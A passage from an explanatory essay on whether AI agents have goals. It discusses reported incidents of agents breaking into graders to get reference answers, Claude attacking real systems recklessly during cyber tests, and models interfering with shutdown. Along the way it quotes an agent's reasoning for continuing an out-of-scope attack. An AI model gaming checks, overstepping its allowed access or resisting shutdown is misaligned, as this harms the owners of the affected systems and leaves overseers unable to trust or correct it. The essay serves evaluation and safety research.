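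He is right that the description leaves out the design. OpenAI set tasks that may have had no solution, gave some agents enormous budgets, and turned off safeguards that its customers' agents have. In training, it had also rewarded a model for breaking into the place where a test kept its reference answer. These facts explain why the agents were persistent and tended to take shortcuts. To predict that agents which already had the answers would look for the grader's code, you would also need to know what the agents were after and what they believed.

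Salvaggio accepts much of this. He often asks what a model is trying to do, and he criticises people who use only the design stance for treating a model as completely predictable. He also says that a machine whose text runs code has acted in the world, whether or not it has intentions. His disagreement with Millière is therefore narrower than the phrase "radical intentionalists" suggests. He rejects the step from a useful description to a mind that really holds beliefs. An interpretationist would say that having beliefs just means fitting a description that keeps predicting this well.

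Salvaggio's worry about responsibility concerns how companies might use the word "wanted", not whether it is true. Saying that a guard dog wanted to bite the postman doesn't excuse an owner who trained it to attack and left the gate open.

### Reckless pursuit of a task

Anthropic also found that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access. In September 2026 the company judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the recklessness of Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most.

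This diagnosis differs from the one that fits OpenAI's agents, many of which wanted the grader's approval after they had given up on the task. According to Anthropic, Claude was still doing what it had been asked to do, but it gave too little weight to the chance that it was harming someone. "Reckless" implies an aim, but not necessarily a bad one. A man who drives at twice the speed limit to get his wife to hospital is reckless, even though he doesn't want to hit anyone.

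What Claude believed matters as much as what it wanted. An actor who fires a gun on stage has done nothing wrong if he has every reason to think it holds blanks, but he is reckless if he has seen a box of live rounds next to it. Researchers could give a model increasingly strong evidence that the system it is attacking is real and record when it stops. If it never stops, they could show it the same evidence in a separate conversation and ask what the evidence suggests. If the model then says the system is real, it understands the evidence but doesn't act on it during the task.

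Anthropic was judging its own models, so an outside check would be valuable. It has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently.

### Clearer instructions as a test

Behaviour that looks like a wish to survive may come from a badly written prompt. In 2025 Palisade Research gave several models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown and kept working, sometimes when the prompt had told them to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign that AI systems had begun to want to stay alive.

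Neel Nanda and a colleague at Google DeepMind suspected a simpler cause. The models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no indication of which mattered more. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to make allowing the shutdown the priority, even if it left problems unsolved, the models they tested stopped interfering.

This was a good test because the two explanations predicted different results. A model that wanted to stay running would have had just as much reason to interfere under the clearer prompt, while a model that was trying to follow its instructions, and had misjudged which ones took priority, would have had no reason to interfere.

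The result suggests that the models did have a goal, which was to finish the problems, and that they kept themselves running in order to do so. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered with shutdown when the prompt explicitly told them not to, so the result doesn't cover every case. Even a model that obeys might have some tendency to keep itself running that a clear order outweighs, as a tired soldier may want to sleep but stay awake on guard.

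Unclear instructions do not explain the Hugging Face incident well. The agents were told in the prompt that only one method was allowed and that any other would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

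The instructions may still have mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave a model the same kind of task with the system prompt and surrounding software that its customers' agents use. That prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds. The model's tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than a hundred. Because OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, the experiments don't show how much each contributed.

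Either way, such a large drop makes it unlikely that the network has an urge to break into things regardless of what it is asked to do. The aim seems to depend on the whole agent, including its prompt.

### Different models, different conduct

Models can behave very differently on the same tests. In a made-up example, one model might cheat in 60% of its runs and another in 1%.

Both predict text, so that fact cannot explain why one cheats sixty times as often as the other, just as it could not explain the difference between the baseball model and the baking model.

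A sceptic can answer that the models predict different text because their developers trained them differently. That is surely part of the truth, but it explains what caused the difference without describing what the training produced. We could say that one model looks for ways to satisfy the grader while the other tries to do the task, or we could say that one of them has a few bad habits.

The rates don't show which is right. A model that often fails at the honest method has more occasions to cheat, as the agents with unsolved tasks did. It may also have a different idea of what the rules allow. Researchers could borrow Everitt and colleagues' approach and compare the models only on tasks that each can do when it can't cheat. If the model with the 60% rate still cheated far more often, lack of ability would not explain the difference.

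A low rate of cheating is not evidence that a model's goal is weak. The model may pursue its tasks just as persistently as one that cheats often, but have a stronger tendency to stay within the rules.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

When two explanations predict the same conduct in every test run so far, it helps to look inside the model. In the best-known case, researchers looked inside Claude as it wrote a couplet and found that it represented the rhyme word "rabbit" before it began the second line.

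The Anthropic researchers who reported this in 2025 also interfered with the model's choice. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though this spoiled the rhyme. The model was therefore choosing its last word before it reached the end of the line.

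This shows that a system which produces one token at a time can look further ahead than the next one. The researchers changed the target and saw the steps change to suit it, which is the kind of experiment needed to look for a desire to win.

But the target was only a word, and there is no evidence that Claude would return to "rabbit" if a user interrupted it, or would prefer rabbits in its next poem. Choosing the word in advance shows that Claude can plan a line, but a lasting desire would have to keep producing new plans after earlier ones had failed or finished.

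Even calling this representation an intention is open to dispute. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses work by the philosopher Williams, who compared representations like it with the standard features of a human intention. They match some of these features well. They can guide the text towards a result at least ten tokens away, and they can stand for something abstract that many different outputs would satisfy.

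Williams is less sure that they involve commitment. When a model is heading for "hat" at the end of a line, "cat" may still influence the wording, so that either word would fit. People usually stop considering alternatives once they have made up their minds, so this looks unlike an intention.

Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a plan B. If you intend to catch a train but choose a route to the station that passes the bus stop, the bus has influenced your route, but you still intend to take the train. The influence of "cat" could therefore reflect either indecision or sensible planning. To find out which, you would have to rule out "hat" halfway through the line and see what the model does, rather than just examine the same representation more closely.

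### Why inner evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede think this problem is general. Researchers who look for beliefs and desires inside a model usually start with a list of what a belief or a desire does, then search for an internal state that does those things. But several different mental states may fit the same list.

Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. In court, her acceptance guides what she says just as a belief would. We can find out whether she believes it by changing the situation, for instance by asking her whether she would leave her children with him. A probe that detects whether a model treats a claim as true would respond to both belief and acceptance.

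Suppose researchers find a pattern in a chess model that is active when White is winning and affects the model's moves. The pattern might be an aim to win, or it might be a forecast of the result, which a good predictor also needs. To find out, the researchers could have the model play Black or comment on a game between two other players. A forecast should still track whether White is winning in both cases, whereas an aim should track Black's success when the model plays Black and have no moves to guide when the model only comments.

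Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. Biologists saw birds flying first, and then they could ask what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede likewise want researchers to start with how a model behaves when its training, prompt, tools and record of the conversation vary, and to use what they find to interpret its internal states. They think research on those states is worthwhile but not enough on its own.

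Behaviour alone can't always reveal a system's goals either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems become more capable, because a system with other aims may behave well as long as doing so serves those aims. For example, a thousand chess games played without cheating would not show whether an agent wants to win or only wants a win recorded.

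A model's internal states might show whether it aims to win honestly or just to have a win recorded, if researchers had first used behaviour to learn how to interpret those states. They could put agents in games where a win can be recorded without being earned, and find the internal state that differs between agents that cheat and those that don't. They could then look for that state in an agent that has never had the chance to cheat.
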